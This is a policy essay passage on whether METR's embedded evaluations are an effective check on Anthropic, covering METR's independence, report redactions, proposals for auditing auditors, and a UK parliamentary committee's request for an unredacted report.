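*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point here, because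 a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's record is reasonable evidence that it is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing problems that included the sample size and framing of a staff survey. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. This record doesn't show that METR would notice a well-hidden problem, or that another auditor would be as frank.

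In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra concedes that outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and learn which evaluators are competent. The November redactions show how much publication depends on the company's consent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

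Another remedy is to check the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports, and funding would have to come from someone other than the audited company. For a classified system, a second cleared reviewer chosen by the legislature could do the same job, since secrecy prevents publication but not a second review.

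A British parliamentary committee is already testing whether Anthropic will accept that kind of check. In late November it asked for the unredacted METR report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that material withheld from publication could still be shared with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
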